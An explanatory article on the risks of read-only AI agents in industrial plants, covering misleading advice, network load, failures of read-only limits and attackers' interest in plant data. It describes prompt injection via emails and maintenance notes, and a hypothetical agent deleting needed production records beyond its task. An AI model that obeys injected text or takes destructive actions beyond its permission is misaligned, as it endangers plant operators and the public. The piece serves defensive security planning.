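# How a read-only AI agent can still cause harm in operational technology

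## Operational technology, AI agents and the meaning of read-only access

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the reactors of a chemical plant. The US standards institute NIST also includes building management and fire control systems in its definition, which appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A fault in OT can injure people, as well as causing the loss of money or secrets that usually results from a fault in office computing.

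Plant owners have begun to install AI agents alongside this equipment. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to look up data, plan several steps and use software tools. Owners often give it read-only access, which lets it read plant data and talk to staff but not send commands to equipment. They assume that a system that cannot move a valve cannot do damage. Whether they are right depends on the agent's other outputs and where they go, which is easiest to follow from the bottom of the plant upwards.

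### One measurement, from the pipe to the office

A town's water treatment works has to control the chlorine in the water it sends out, because too little lets bacteria survive in the mains and too much makes the water unpleasant and eventually harmful to drink. An analyser on the outlet pipe turns the chlorine concentration, say 0.8 milligrams per litre, into an electrical signal. The analyser belongs to level 0 of the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme for sorting plant equipment and networks into layers. Level 0 contains the field devices, which include sensors that measure and actuators, such as pumps and valves, that move things.

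The signal runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer at level 1. The PLC repeats one short program all day, with no person involved. It reads its inputs, compares the chlorine value with a target, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump.

Operators become involved at level 2, where they use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to monitor and control equipment, often over long distances. SCADA collects readings from the controllers and displays them on a screen. Operators can also use it to change the chlorine target, start a standby pump or switch a controller to manual. If the chlorine reading falls below a limit that engineers have set, perhaps 0.5, SCADA adds a line to the alarm list. The alarm doesn't change the water itself, so it has an effect only if someone reads it and acts.

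At level 3 the same reading goes into the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements over time. Engineers search it for slow trends, such as a pump that draws a little more current every month. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where staff plan maintenance, buy chemicals and write reports for the regulator, often using a copy of the historian's data. Every plant also keeps engineering data, which consists of lasting documents such as network diagrams, control logic, asset lists and alarm limits.

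A safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this chain and automatically brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. At a waterworks that stores chlorine as a gas, for example, it might shut the supply valve when a detector picks up a leak, whatever the PLC or the operator is doing. Engineers design an SIS to fail much less often than ordinary controls, though any design can still fail.

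### What agents and assistants do in plants in 2026

Most of the products on sale help people read all this. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant runs on the company's distributed control system, which does for a single site such as a refinery roughly what PLCs and SCADA do for the waterworks. According to Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), Cesar Bravo, an AI director at Honeywell, told a user conference in October 2024 that the assistant writes a handover report at shift change, gives step-by-step help with alarms and answers questions in a chat window. When an alarm comes in, it searches the plant's history for similar patterns and for what operators did about them. Bravo said it was meant "to help the operator to make better decisions". Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch in March, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies,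 and said the assistant gives an average of five to ten minutes' warning before an alarm incident. One pilot site was TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI-assisted control room pilot* (2025).

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their controllers, has an assistant in use at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes how it explains a trip, an automatic protective shutdown. Software first turns the controller's own export file into a map of signals and logic blocks. When an engineer asks what can set off a given protection signal, fixed code traces the map backwards, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text, puts the result into words. Identifying which of the possible causes occurred requires measurements archived in the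 historian. In a replay of a trip from October 2025, these showed that a valve had stuck, because the controller had commanded it to move from 100 to 40 while its measured position stayed near 97. The assistant's link to the alarm server and historian is "read-only, advisory-only". Site rules forbid sending data outside the plant, so the model runs on a server inside it.

Security teams also use AI assistants, such as EmberAI, which the industrial security company Dragos launched in June 2026. Analysts can ask it about assets, vulnerabilities and network activity in plain language. According to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), the company says that customer data stays in the customer's environment and that analysts make the final decision. In maintenance, an assistant can link an unusual sensor reading to likely failures and repairs.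 *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes this use and adds that a wrong answer may mislead decision-makers.

The figure of five to ten minutes is Honeywell's own, and the announcement gives no rate of false predictions. That rate matters because an assistant that gave a false warning every fifteen minutes would also be early for most real alarms. Fu and Gabriel also work for the manufacturer, but they are open about the gaps in their evidence. Another language model scored their assistant's method at 94% for correctness on 40 template questions, and they report no measured change in how quickly operators respond or how well the plants run.

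There is less evidence from outside the vendors, and it is less favourable. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four had reached a pilot, none reported sustained operation, and the reviewers judged none ready for industry to adopt now. Buildings are an easier setting than refineries, although published studies lag behind what companies install. A commentator in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* described industrial adoption as limited, with some organisations piloting language-model assistants. In *Agentic AI in OT* (2026), Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at a firm that builds industrial control systems, place most deployments in the earliest phase, where agents watch for anomalies and flag them for a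 person. They also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules. Some control rooms do have these assistants, but the claim that they make plants run better relies almost entirely on statements from the companies selling them.

The vendors' claim that people decide is easier to accept, with two qualifications. First, Control Global reports that an operator using Honeywell's assistant can pick from a list of likely actions and start one "with a single click". If that click reaches equipment, the product is advisory but not read-only, and only the operator's judgement keeps a suggestion from becoming a command. Second, by mid-2026 Honeywell had made the assistant part of a larger product, Experion Cognition, which it promotes as a step towards autonomous control rooms, according to SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI-powered Experion Cognition*.

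### An agent at the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks installs an agent that reads the historian, the alarm list and the maintenance notes but has no write permission on any plant system. The utility has no computer powerful enough to run a good language model, so the agent sends what it has read to a model that another company hosts outside the plant, and gets text back. It then gives the operators a summary at shift change, a ranking of the open alarms, and an explanation when somebody asks. Everything an agent tells people in this way is its advisory output.

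At 3:10 one morning, the chlorine reading drops below its limit and triggers an alarm. The agent finds a maintenance note from Tuesday about a fouled analyser and two similar dips in the historian that week, both harmless. It sends no command, but writes that the analyser is probably fouled again and that dosing needs no change. If this is right, the operator saves some time and avoids overdosing the town's water. If the dosing pump has lost its supply, under-treated water flows into the mains while the operator waits for a technician to clean a working analyser.

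Read-only access closes one output of this agent, commands to equipment. It leaves three open.

The first is the agent's requests. Reading over a network is itself an action, because the agent sends a query and some machine has to do work to answer it. A question about last night's chlorine takes the historian very little work, while a request for ten years of readings from every sensor takes more. Some plant equipment is much less able to handle extra traffic than a database is. In a fictional planning example for a generator, CISA and its partners require that data collection never use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.

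The agent also stores and passes on data, which it can do without write access to any equipment. Each time it calls the outside model, it sends readings, equipment names and the text of maintenance notes beyond the plant's boundary. The model's provider may log this data, and the agent may keep some of it in its own memory.

A read-only agent can also cause harm through what it tells people. The operator at the waterworks has the permissions that the agent lacks. If the agent persuades the operator to raise the chlorine target, or to leave it alone, the effect on the water is the same as if the agent had sent a command, though it comes later and less reliably.

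In prompt injection, an AI model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. This works because a language model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through a source the agent consults, such as a web search. At the waterworks, it could arrive in a contractor's free-text maintenance note. Read-only access does not prevent this, because the agent takes in the text by reading it. It does limit what a hijacked agent can do. The agent still cannot start a pump, though it can misuse any output that remains open.

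### The argument for read-only access

Read-only access is still useful, most obviously because it stops the agent from operating equipment directly. A model that invents a fact, misreads a unit or follows an injected instruction cannot change the physical process by itself. With a write-enabled agent, the same mistake could reach the dosing pump within seconds. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

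A person also has to act on the agent's advice before it can affect the process, and that person has sources of information the agent lacks. The operator at the waterworks can take a sample by hand, check a second analyser or ring the technician who wrote Tuesday's note. Harm through advice is usually slower, which leaves time for another alarm, the next shift or the SIS to catch it. The utility can also switch off a read-only agent at any moment without disturbing the process, as long as the staff still know how to work without it.

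Several groups therefore recommend starting with read-only access or something close to it. ASD's ACSC and its partners, writing about computing in general, tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, widen their access and autonomy in phases, and roll these back after failures. They also suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles for agents. Krans and Idzikowski consider the risks "more contained" while people make the decisions and take the actions, and expect trust to grow from that starting point. Neubauer and colleagues find that human-supervised uses, including operator support grounded in documents, merit trials soon, but they leave autonomous operation at the research stage.

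The argument is a good reason to prefer read-only agents to agents that can write. It is weaker evidence that read-only agents are safe, because each benefit depends on a condition. The agent is kept from operating equipment only if the read-only limit holds technically. Having a person between the agent and the equipment helps only if that person checks the agent's advice, and people tend to follow automated advice without looking at other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. Time to review the advice helps only when the operator has it. If an assistant's warning comes five to ten minutes before an alarm, as Honeywell reports for its pilot projects, the operator has those same minutes to judge whether the warning is right and act on it.

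### Keeping monitoring apart from control

Engineers in the process industries had worked on part of this problem before language models were used in control rooms. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemicals and related industries, presented the main features of its NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) in November 2016. Smart sensors and field devices were producing large amounts of data that plants could not easily access. NOA adds a second channel that carries this data out alongside the existing control system, with what NAMUR describes as "no impact on the automation system". A joint status report from the German industry association ZVEI (2021) goes further and states that the second channel cannot affect the availability or security of installed equipment under any circumstances.

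The design divides a plant's computing into three security zones: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on the site, and monitoring and optimisation elsewhere. Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* explains that data passes outwards from the core through a security gateway that allows flow in only one direction. The strictest version of such a barrier is a one-way gateway, or data diode, which is hardware that lets data out and physically blocks incoming traffic. A server then gathers the data for applications on the site or in the cloud, including, according to ZVEI, artificial intelligence. By 2021 Bayer was collecting data in this way on the health of more than 4,000 measuring points. Industrial Production Worldwide's *Steering Committee reviews practicality of NOA specifications* (2025) reports that NAMUR, ZVEI and a third body, PI, have since joined forces to establish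 NOA as an open standard.

If the waterworks agent sat in an outer zone, it would query a copy of the data, and a true one-way barrier would keep its requests from reaching a PLC. Such a barrier is a firmer limit than an account permission, which an administrator can quickly change. It does much less to stop data from leaving the plant, because NOA is meant to get data out, although its designers do call for confidentiality.

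NOA's designers foresaw a need for monitoring software to send recommendations back into control, and they wrote a procedure for it called verification of request. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the steps. The plant's side authenticates the sender and checks its authority, verifies the request, translates it into the plant's internal terms, accepts it and then verifies the translation. The sender can follow the request's progress but learns nothing about the plant's inner workings. On the night shift at the waterworks, if the agent recommends a higher chlorine target on a screen and the operator types it in, the recommendation reaches the PLC as the operator's own command, without going through any of those steps. The operator is then the only check on it, apart from whatever limits SCADA places on operators' entries.

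### What the joint guidance asks of read-only systems

The fullest official statement on AI in plants is the voluntary guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency's official summary (NSA, 2025) highlights the advice to push data from the plant to a separate AI system where appropriate and to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions. When data is pushed, the plant initiates the transfer, so the AI system doesn't need standing access to the plant. The full text also covers which kinds of plant data most need protecting.

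The agencies distinguish passive from active AI as a matter of degree. Active systems directly influence control, so the agencies call for caution and more points at which a person can intervene. For "more passive" systems, which make recommendations, they suggest using the plant's existing change management process, in which staff propose, review and approve changes. That process suits a proposal to replace a bearing next month, but it is poorly suited to the chlorine alarm at ten past three, because staff don't convene a review during an alarm.

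The agencies call for safeguards even when an AI system only monitors a plant. Their worked example is a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and only recommends when to take equipment out of service. They would have engineers run statistical checks for outlying predictions, watch the system's performance on a dashboard, log all its inputs and outputs with timestamps, test it regularly by attacking it, and control what it can send over the network. The fictional generator assessment suggests why these safeguards are needed. In that assessment, the AI is meant to predict failures 30 days ahead, and the agencies name the risk that staff replace equipment too early. The AI could cause that loss without issuing any command, because staff would turn its forecast into a work order.

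The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. CyberScoop gives the example of a water treatment plant where a generative model might misinterpret odd sensor readings and base a recommendation on them. Read strictly, the agencies' warning still allows a model to advise the people who make safety decisions. But the same entry in the guidance lists unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production as possible results when false information reaches human decision makers. An operator who accepts the agent's account of the chlorine alarm without taking a sample has effectively let the agent decide, and the guidance offers no test for telling when that has happened.

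The agencies also wrote that language models typically run on the business network, at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on exported data, while older kinds of predictive model run nearer the machinery. Vendors have since begun using language models closer to the machinery. Honeywell's assistant uses them to analyse data in real time within the control system's network, and GE Vernova's reads directly from the alarm server and the historian.

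## When reading disturbs equipment or the read-only limit does not hold

An agent that runs close to the machinery, as Honeywell's and GE Vernova's do, may share a network with the controllers. A permitted read can then disrupt the equipment that has to answer it. An agent meant only to read may also be able to write, because the read-only limit appears in the design documents but is not enforced in the system. These problems need different remedies, since removing write permissions does not help a controller that stalls when it gets too many queries.

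### How a query can stall a controller

In many older PLCs, one small processor both runs the control program and handles network messages, so every message takes processor time away from the program. The program must finish each cycle on time, often within a few hundredths of a second, or a built-in timer halts the controller.

Some of those messages are not meant for the controller. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007) explained in a notice to reactor owners that devices on a basic Ethernet network broadcast packets of data to every other device, and each one has to spend time reading a packet before it can ignore it. A 10-megabit network can carry almost 15,000 of the smallest packets per second. If a controller needed a tenth of a millisecond to open and discard each one, a full network would give it 1.5 seconds of work every second, on top of controlling the pump. According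 to the NRC, the result is a delayed response to new commands or a complete lock-up.

A single message can also crash a controller. Many older controllers run network software written for closed networks, where a few known machines sent a small set of expected messages. Some of that software crashes when it receives anything else. Northwest State's *Nmap* describes a lab exercise in which students at the Ohio college scan a network that includes a PLC, knowing that the scan will crash it. The exercise teaches them to be careful with the same scanning tool in a working plant.

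A milder problem occurs on slow links, where an agent's queries can delay readings without crashing anything. Suppose the waterworks has thirty remote pumping stations on one radio channel, and SCADA queries them in turn, at one second each, so it gets a fresh reading from every station twice a minute. If an agent sends one extra query to each station in every round, the round takes a full minute, and an alarm from the last station can arrive thirty seconds later than before. The operators may not notice that the readings on their screens are older.

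### Accidents during scans

NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, records three accidents that people caused while looking at a network or testing it. Two happened during ping sweeps, which send a short message to each address on a network to see which machines reply. During a sweep of a SCADA network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, one arm left standby and swung 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. In the other case, staff at a chip factory swept the network to inventory its machines. A system that controlled production hung, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

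In the third accident, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that led to the SCADA system and caused that system to freeze, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

These accidents are more than twenty years old, and the guide names no sites and does not explain why a message that only asks for a reply would make an arm move. They are poor evidence of how often such accidents happen now, but they show that the sender cannot tell from a query's content whether it is harmless, because the effect depends on the software that receives it.

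Unlike an agent that reads only the historian, an agent with a general-purpose network tool might send a ping sweep, particularly if someone asks it for an up-to-date asset list, which is what the chip factory wanted.

### The Browns Ferry shutdown

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. These pumps drive water through the reactor core, and a reactor of this type can become unstable if it loses that flow at high power. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. They found that the pumps' speed controllers had stopped responding, and restarted the controllers by switching their power off and on. A PLC in the plant's water-purifying system had failed at the same moment. The controllers and the PLC were on the same plant network.

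The plant's owner concluded that excessive network traffic had made the pump controllers malfunction. Its staff tested the controllers and found that they failed at traffic levels the plant's 10-megabit network could carry. The staff could not determine the source of the traffic. The PLC might have failed first and flooded the network, or excessive traffic from elsewhere might have stopped both the PLC and the pump controllers. The PLC's manufacturer thought the second explanation was more likely.

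A year later, the source was still unknown. In a July letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) ruled out a cause outside the plant because the controllers had no remote access and the control network was physically separate from networks that led outside. Eric Byres, a security specialist consulted on the case, told IT World Canada that he suspected faulty networking code in the pump controllers, a known flaw that had already stopped similar systems in food, steel and pulp plants. A commentator in Control Global's *Network Design and Testing* (2007) suggested a faulty device or an ordinary IT network scan, but acknowledged that the cause could not be determined from the published details.

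Browns Ferry is good evidence that traffic alone can stop large pumps, but it doesn't show that a read has ever done so. Later accounts have also exaggerated the danger. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear facilities vulnerable to hacks, report finds* repeats a think tank's claim that the failure nearly caused a meltdown. Byres said it was nowhere near one, and the NRC found that every safety system had worked as designed. The NRC still objected that the event had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems".

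Newer network faults have had similar consequences. Unit 1 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down about 40 minutes after staff replaced a failed switch in the turbine's control network, according to Control Global's *When digital communications became safety critical*, which draws on an NRC inspection report of July 2026. The staff were doing routine network maintenance and did not intend to affect the turbine.

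### Passive listening and active polling

Monitoring software can get plant data by passive listening, without sending the controllers anything. A network switch copies traffic to a spare port, or a device called a tap splits the signal on the cable. SCADA already queries the waterworks PLC for the chlorine value every second or so, and the software can read each answer this way without adding to the PLC's load.

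However, a listener records only what other machines send. If the controller of a standby pump sends nothing for months, it won't appear in the listener's asset list. Details such as a controller's software version, which security staff need to look up known flaws, may never cross the network in normal operation. Active polling fills these gaps and gives more current information by querying each device directly, but it brings back the risks of load and unexpected messages. Engineers can reduce those risks by using only queries that the manufacturer supports, sending them slowly to one device at a time, and trying them on a spare controller first.

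This kind of testing works better for conventional monitoring software than for an AI agent. Conventional software repeats a fixed list of queries, so a week on a test bench covers most of what it will ever send. An agent investigating an alarm makes up its queries as it goes. It might check the chlorine value, then the pump speed, then 40 related measurements, and retry if a reply is slow. A slow reply may mean that the controller is overloaded, in which case retrying adds to the load. The number of queries hardly matters to the equipment if they all go to the historian or another stored copy. If they go to the PLC, ordinary software outside the model has to limit how many the agent can send.

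A limit on total traffic, like the 80% of bandwidth in the agencies' generator example, protects the network as a whole. But a fragile controller can still crash on a single message that its software cannot handle, even if the network is nearly idle.

### The Hatch shutdown

At Browns Ferry, the pump controllers stopped responding. In the best-known case of a monitoring computer interfering with a plant, the control system instead responded to a computer that was only supposed to collect data.

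The most reliable record of the shutdown itself is the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). At 2:46 p.m. on 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch plant was running at full power when it lost the supply of water to its reactor. The protection system automatically shut the reactor down as the water level fell. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark, roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Emergency systems that had started during the fall then restored the level, though one of them delivered water unsteadily until operators took manual control.

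The plant filed that report within three hours, while it was still investigating why the water had stopped, so this account of the cause relies on later sources. According to Computerworld's *When system updates can kill*, someone had updated the software on a networked system that monitored the plant. The updated system then sent a reset over a two-way link, wiping the corresponding data on the primary control system. Nuclear Engineering International also describes the shutdown as an unintended consequence of a contractor's update. The reactor stayed off for 48 hours, and the plant afterwards cut the network connection between the two systems.

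The press accounts are brief and do not trace each step from the reset data to the loss of water. The NRC report shows that water actually stopped flowing and the level fell, which rules out the harmless explanation that the plant shut down over missing data while the reactor was fine.

People at Hatch thought of the observing computer as a monitor because of the work it did, and nobody had decided to let it control anything. But its link could carry messages in both directions, which had no effect until a software update led the computer to send something harmful. An AI agent gives the same kind of link more chances to fail, because its maker may replace the model, the instructions or the tools several times a year.

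### Where a plant can enforce the limit

A plant can enforce the read-only limit in several places, and "read-only" in a sales brochure may refer to any of them. Where the limit is enforced determines what has to go wrong before the agent can write.

| Where the limit sits | What stops a write | What must fail before a write becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's instructions tell it only to read | The model misjudges a request or follows injected text, and it has a tool that can write |
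| List of tools | The surrounding software gives the model only tools for reading | A tool can do more than its name suggests, or an update adds a new one |
| Account permissions | The server refuses changes from the agent's account | The account has more rights than its owner believes, or the agent can reach equipment that doesn't check accounts |
| Filtering gateway | A device on the network inspects each message and passes only read requests | Someone sets a rule wrongly, the filter misinterprets a message, or traffic has another route |
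| One-way gateway | The hardware has no path for incoming traffic | Traffic has another route into the plant, or the agent already runs inside it |

An instruction is the weakest of these limits because it works only if the model obeys it. A prompt injection that changes what the model tries to do also removes this limit. The other limits, if set up correctly, work whatever the model tries to do.

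Tool lists can fail to keep an agent read-only in less obvious ways. A tool named "query the historian" may accept any database command, including one that deletes records. A tool that runs short programs, which many agents use for calculations, can send network messages unless someone has blocked it. The plant's owner may be unable to check what a tool can do. CISA and its partners warn that vendors who disclose too little about their AI can leave customers unaware of functions that make external connections or change standard engineering workflows.

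Account permissions are a reliable limit on a server that checks them, such as a modern historian, but much of the equipment below the historian does not check them. Many industrial protocols, the message formats that controllers use, were designed when only trusted machines could reach the network, and they do not authenticate commands. A controller that uses such a protocol carries out a correctly formed command from any computer that can reach it. A read-only historian account would not protect the waterworks' PLC if the agent's server were on the same network as the PLC and the agent had a tool that could send messages there, because the account limits only what the agent can do on the historian.

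A filtering gateway deals with this by controlling the route itself. It must parse the plant's protocol well enough to tell a read from a write, which is harder when manufacturers add their own message types. Because the gateway lets reads through, it protects a fragile controller from queries only if it also limits their number.

People can also be wrong about whether a boundary exists. Suppose the waterworks tests its agent on a network that staff believe is isolated, but a misconfigured switch connects that network to the real one. The staff may let the agent send any command because they think only spare equipment can receive it, and some of those commands could reach working pumps.

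### Agents that inherit an engineer's rights

The table applies only if the plant knows it has an agent. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers also try out AI tools on their own. A tool on an engineer's laptop usually has no account of its own and works inside the engineer's session, with the engineer's rights. If the engineer has logged in to SCADA or to the software that changes control logic, an agent that can operate the laptop can use those programs too. The plant's servers cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the engineer's, because both arrive under the engineer's name.

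Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* gives a hypothetical example. An engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop, and the agent deletes several folders of large files that look unused. The files are on a shared drive that the laptop reaches through a remote session, and they hold production records the company needs for compliance reviews and investigations. The agent sends no command to any machine, and the engineer has permission to delete the files.

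The article describes scenarios but no recorded incidents, so it cannot show how often this happens. It requires no unusual setup, though, because programs normally run with the rights of the logged-in user. This also makes the term "read-only" hard to apply. An engineer who uses an agent only to summarise logs may sincerely call it read-only, even though it can change whatever the engineer can.

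Giving the agent a separate account with narrower rights solves most of this for tools the plant has approved. For unapproved tools, a plant can keep the computers that change control logic apart from those used for email and reports, and restrict which programs staff may install on them.

### Preventing each failure

The surest protection against disturbance is to keep the agent's queries away from the equipment, for example by giving it a copy of the data, as NAMUR's design does. If the agent needs something only a controller can supply, engineers can put a device in front of the controller that limits how many messages get through, whoever sends them. The owner of Browns Ferry took both kinds of measure. It disconnected the pump controllers from the plant network before restarting the reactor, did the same on Unit 2, and later gave each unit's controllers a firewall that restricted connections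 and traffic. Such a firewall protects the controllers whether the excess traffic comes from a faulty PLC or an overactive agent.

A plant can protect the read-only limit by enforcing it outside the model, in more than one place, and then testing it. CISA and its partners advise owners to treat an AI system like any other new OT system and to route new connections through the plant's existing access controls. They also advise testing the system for safety effects such as delay, on separate test equipment if possible. To test the limit itself, engineers can connect the agent's server to a spare controller through the same gateway and accounts it will use in the plant, attempt a harmless write, and confirm that it is refused. They need to repeat this test after every update, because the trouble at Hatch came just after one.

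A one-way gateway prevents both failures on the link where it sits. The usual design has a light source on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so neither a query nor a command can travel inwards, whatever the software at either end does. Because the agent cannot request anything, the plant-side software has to send data selected in advance. The plant side also gets no confirmation that the data arrived. If some is lost, the agent may work from old readings unless software on the receiving side checks for gaps.

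The guarantee about commands covers only that link, not a maintenance company's remote connection, a laptop that someone carries from the office to the control room, or a software update on a memory stick. It does not protect against an agent that runs on the plant side, as GE Vernova's does. It also does not stop data from leaving the plant or operators from acting on the agent's advice.

A one-way gateway between the control system and the observing computer at Hatch would have let the data out and blocked the reset. Such a gateway would not have helped at Browns Ferry, because the traffic started on the same side of the gateway as the pumps.

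## What observing a plant is worth to an attacker

A one-way gateway blocks commands but lets data out by design. How much that matters depends on what an attacker could do with the data. If the waterworks' PLC is one of the many that don't check who sends a command, an intruder who reaches its network can probably stop the dosing pump within minutes. The operators will then get an alarm and take over by hand. Sending under-treated water into the town unnoticed is much harder. The intruder has to know which of several hundred numbered values in the PLC is the chlorine target, how far it can move before an alarm sounds, which other analyser would reveal the change, and what the operators usually do at that hour. A read-only agent at the waterworks handles much of this information every night.

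### The two stages of an attack

In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) turned this difference into a model of how attacks on plants develop. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs the process, including the PLCs and SCADA. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Analysts at Lockheed Martin adapted it to break-ins on office networks in 2011, but Assante and Lee thought an attack on a plant needed a second chain.

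In Stage 1, attackers research the target, break in, set up a way to stay in contact and collect information. This resembles ordinary espionage, and many campaigns go no further. In Stage 2, they develop an attack for that particular plant, test it on similar or identical equipment, and deliver it. Assante and Lee expect attackers to develop the attack mostly from stolen data, because experimenting on the live plant would risk discovery. The plant's defenders therefore have little chance of noticing this work, and a long time may pass between the theft and the attack.

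Stage 2 is necessary because two plants can use the same model of PLC to run different processes. According to Assante and Lee, attackers need extensive knowledge to affect a plant "in a meaningful and designed way". Simply disrupting the control system is much easier.

Their two case studies show how differently Stage 1 can end. The Stuxnet malware reportedly destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Investigators believe its makers first collected data for years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the engineers on site. The Havex malware gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but by late 2015 researchers had found no resulting attack.

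MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK for ICS. One of its categories, *Collection* (2018), lists 11 techniques for gathering "domain knowledge" about a plant, which can help an attacker plan, carry out and revise an attack. Some of them, such as intercepting radio signals, are not part of an agent's normal work. Others are much like the waterworks agent's job. They include taking documents from shared repositories, watching the process's state through historian data, and learning which label belongs to which measurement. An agent does these things with permission and for a different purpose, but it ends up with the same kind of information.

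### US gas pipelines, 2011 to 2013

CISA's *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*, written with the FBI and published in 2021, is the clearest official account of attackers choosing this kind of information. Attackers whom the US government identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored sent deceptive emails to pipeline company staff. The government counted 23 targeted operators. It confirmed break-ins at 13 and near misses at 3, but could not determine how deeply the attackers had got into the other 7.

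The intruders searched document stores for files about SCADA. They took system manuals, lists of remote sites, staff lists, passwords and details of who had which permissions. CISA and the FBI concluded that the intruders could have used this material to operate pipelines remotely, with physical consequences, but found no sign that they had tried. The agencies judged that the intrusion was meant to help China develop the ability to damage or disrupt pipelines.

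One victim set out decoy documents, some apparently about SCADA and others about finance and business. The intruders took the SCADA decoys within 15 minutes and ignored the financial ones. This was a single test, reported by the company itself, but it is better evidence of what the attackers wanted than a list of stolen files, because they had both kinds of document to choose from.

Much of what the attackers took, including the passwords and dial-up numbers, would help someone get into a control system. The manuals and site lists would be more useful for deciding what to do once inside. The campaign therefore shows that attackers value plant documents, but it doesn't show that they had worked out how to make a pipeline fail.

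### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine for several hours. They took over the operators' own control software and opened breakers at 27 or more substations. The US government attributes the attack to Russia.

The most detailed public study is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC with the training institute SANS. E-ISAC is the body through which North American electricity companies share threat information. The study found that the attackers appeared to have gained access more than six months before the power cut. It rated their capacity for long reconnaissance as their strongest capability, above their tools and technical expertise.

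The three companies used different control software, and the attackers had to learn to operate each version. At one or more companies, they also found the backup power supply for the company's own building and set it to disconnect, so that staff would lose power along with customers. They could hardly have known to do this without spending time in the network beforehand.

The evidence for the months of study is mostly indirect. E-ISAC infers them from how well the attackers coordinated the three attacks. It acknowledges that there is too little information to establish whether they took any data, although it later assumes they did when discussing defences. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attack "probably" followed extensive reconnaissance. This report is based on a US government team's interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and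 the team could not review the technical evidence for itself.

The attackers also needed less process knowledge than the makers of Stuxnet. Opening a breaker is one of the simplest commands in a power grid, and the operators' screens show which breaker is which. The attackers spent some of the six months stealing passwords. Their knowledge of the companies helped them hit three at once and slow the repairs, but it didn't let them damage the grid itself, and power returned the same day.

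### Littleton and Volt Typhoon

In November 2023, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serve two small towns in Massachusetts, discovered intruders in their network. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders stayed for more than 300 days, according to Dragos, which helped remove them. Dragos said they were looking for the utility's OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of its grid, which could show them "exactly where to attack" if they ever moved to Stage 2.

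Dragos's published case study is a marketing document and gives less information. It confirms that the intruders collected data on OT systems and says they took no sensitive customer data. Dragos calls the group VOLTZITE and says it overlaps with Volt Typhoon, US agencies' name for a Chinese state-sponsored group.

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) partly supports this. In it, US agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to move from office networks into OT to disrupt it. They found signs of footholds at least five years old. In one confirmed case, the intruders had reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. Some victims were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important locations, which may explain why a state would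 target a utility as small as Littleton's.

The agencies' overview describes a group that repeatedly steals passwords, explores quietly and otherwise does little. The agencies say their own observations match industry reports that the group explores networks without taking data. At Littleton the intruders wanted plant documents, so that case is either an exception or an example of something the overview leaves out. The Littleton case is good evidence that such a group seeks operating knowledge, but the details come from the company that sold Littleton its monitoring system.

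### Control loops and alarm data in 2025

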